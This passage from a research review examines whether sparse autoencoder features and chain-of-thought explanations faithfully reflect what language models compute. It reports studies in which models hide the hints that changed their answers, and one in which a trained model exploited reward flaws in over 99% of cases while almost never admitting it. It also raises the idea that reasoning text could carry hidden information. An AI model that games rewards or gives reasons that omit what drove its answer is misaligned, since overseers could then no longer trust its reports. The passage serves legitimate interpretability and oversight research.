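By this standard, only the probing gap is within the noise of single runs. The editing gap looks reliable only because the threshold ignores differences between training runs. Korznikov's editing scores for the fully trained SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds, nearly five times the gap. The thresholds also come from a different SAE, though it was trained on the same layer of the same model.

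Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. Scores on two tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, got worse with training in some settings, and he recommends against using either. The tests' rankings of similar SAEs were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed a lot. Removal tests for saliency maps had disagreed in much the same way. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

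Korznikov could compare the scores from some tests with the truth by training SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Automatic scoring and causal editing can't be checked this way, because automatic scoring requires real text and causal editing requires a real language model. These two of the three scores in Korznikov's summary are therefore repeatable but unvalidated.

More training data may not improve some of these scores much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to SAEs trained on 500 million in probing and causal editing, though the gap was larger in automatic scoring.

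### Tests of what a feature does

Other researchers have looked for tests that a random dictionary would fail. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

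The researchers then deleted features and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Unstable features, which almost never reappeared, are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable feature. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to spelling rather than meaning.

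A feature can reappear across SAEs without having been learned, because a word with a fixed embedding leaves a consistent trace even in an untrained network, and several SAEs could all find it. Features that don't reappear aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, which each SAE divides up differently.

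Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects of features directly, though on image models. Li removed one feature, then separately removed its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second removal has the same effect at half the strength. Between 12% and 70% of the matched features passed, depending on the model and layer, and none passed when the second SAE had random directions.

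This test separates trained from random SAEs where the usual scores do not, but random SAEs were very unlikely to pass it. At the layer where the feature is removed, the same error cannot fall below 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. Reaching 0.25 therefore requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Among a few thousand random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions, the best match for a given feature has a cosine of roughly 0.15. Li shows that many learned features have reproducible effects, but not that their names describe those effects.

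Features can also be fragile, like saliency maps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. They studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features at a time, so a feature just above the cutoff can fall below it after a small change in wording. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, even as reconstruction improved. Some of these features may correctly turn off because they track a word that the paraphrase removed, but in that case it is wrong to describe them as concepts.

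SAEs may still be useful even where their features are not faithful. *Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, defends them as a way to control what a model writes, claiming in its title that they can outperform simple baselines. Successful steering is evidence about the effect of adding a direction, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses that direction without the intervention.

### Reasons that the model writes

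A language model can also explain itself in words. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that models are good at producing explanations that sound logical, and that the demand for friendly, conversational systems favours plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Herman had worried that researchers would select explanation methods by human ratings. The pressure towards plausibility is more direct for language models, because developers train the models themselves on human preferences. Unfaithful explanations would therefore be unsurprising, but the argument is not evidence of how common they are.

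The hint test provides a measurement. It applies to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer moves to that option, check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

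Suppose 40 of 100 answers change to the hinted option, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention the hint. The score is 10/40, or 25%. Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models do not always answer the same way twice, so a careful test has to correct for chance.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Biasing cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The team read 426 explanations for answers that matched the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

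Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the environments it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of cases. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.

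A low score is strong evidence of an omission, because the experimenter knows that the hint changed the answer. But a model could mention every hint and still give false reasons on questions without one, so a high score is much weaker evidence of faithfulness.

Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes increase together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) measured faithfulness by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them affect the output. They treated an explanation as faithful to the extent that it depended on the same activations as the answer. Models with alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences, tended to score higher on both faithfulness and plausibility.

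This pattern across models does not show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one. The measure can also miss unfaithfulness that the hint test detects. If a hint leads a model to choose C and to invent an argument for C, the answer and the argument both depend on the hint, so they could score as consistent even though the argument never mentions the hint.

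### Where the comparison with saliency maps fails

Reading a language model's written explanation, like looking at a heatmap, does not reveal whether the model used the factors mentioned. The weight randomization test is useless for written explanations because random weights turn the text into gibberish. Every explanation therefore changes and passes the test, including false ones.

A saliency map is produced after the prediction and cannot affect it, whereas a model reads its own chain of thought as it writes the answer, so the text may be part of the computation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks and usually stayed the same on others. On most tasks, larger models tended to depend less on the text.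 A reason that a user asks for after the answer cannot have contributed to it, so in this respect it is closer to a saliency map.

Even when a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the model may not use the text in the way a reader would interpret it. Jacovi and Goldberg's selector could signal its decision through the position of the highlighted words, and a chain of thought could in principle carry information through its phrasing. A chain of thought can also omit a step that the model computed internally.

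The usual hints make such omissions easy, because a model can follow "the answer is C" without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used hints that helped only if the model worked through a problem. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.
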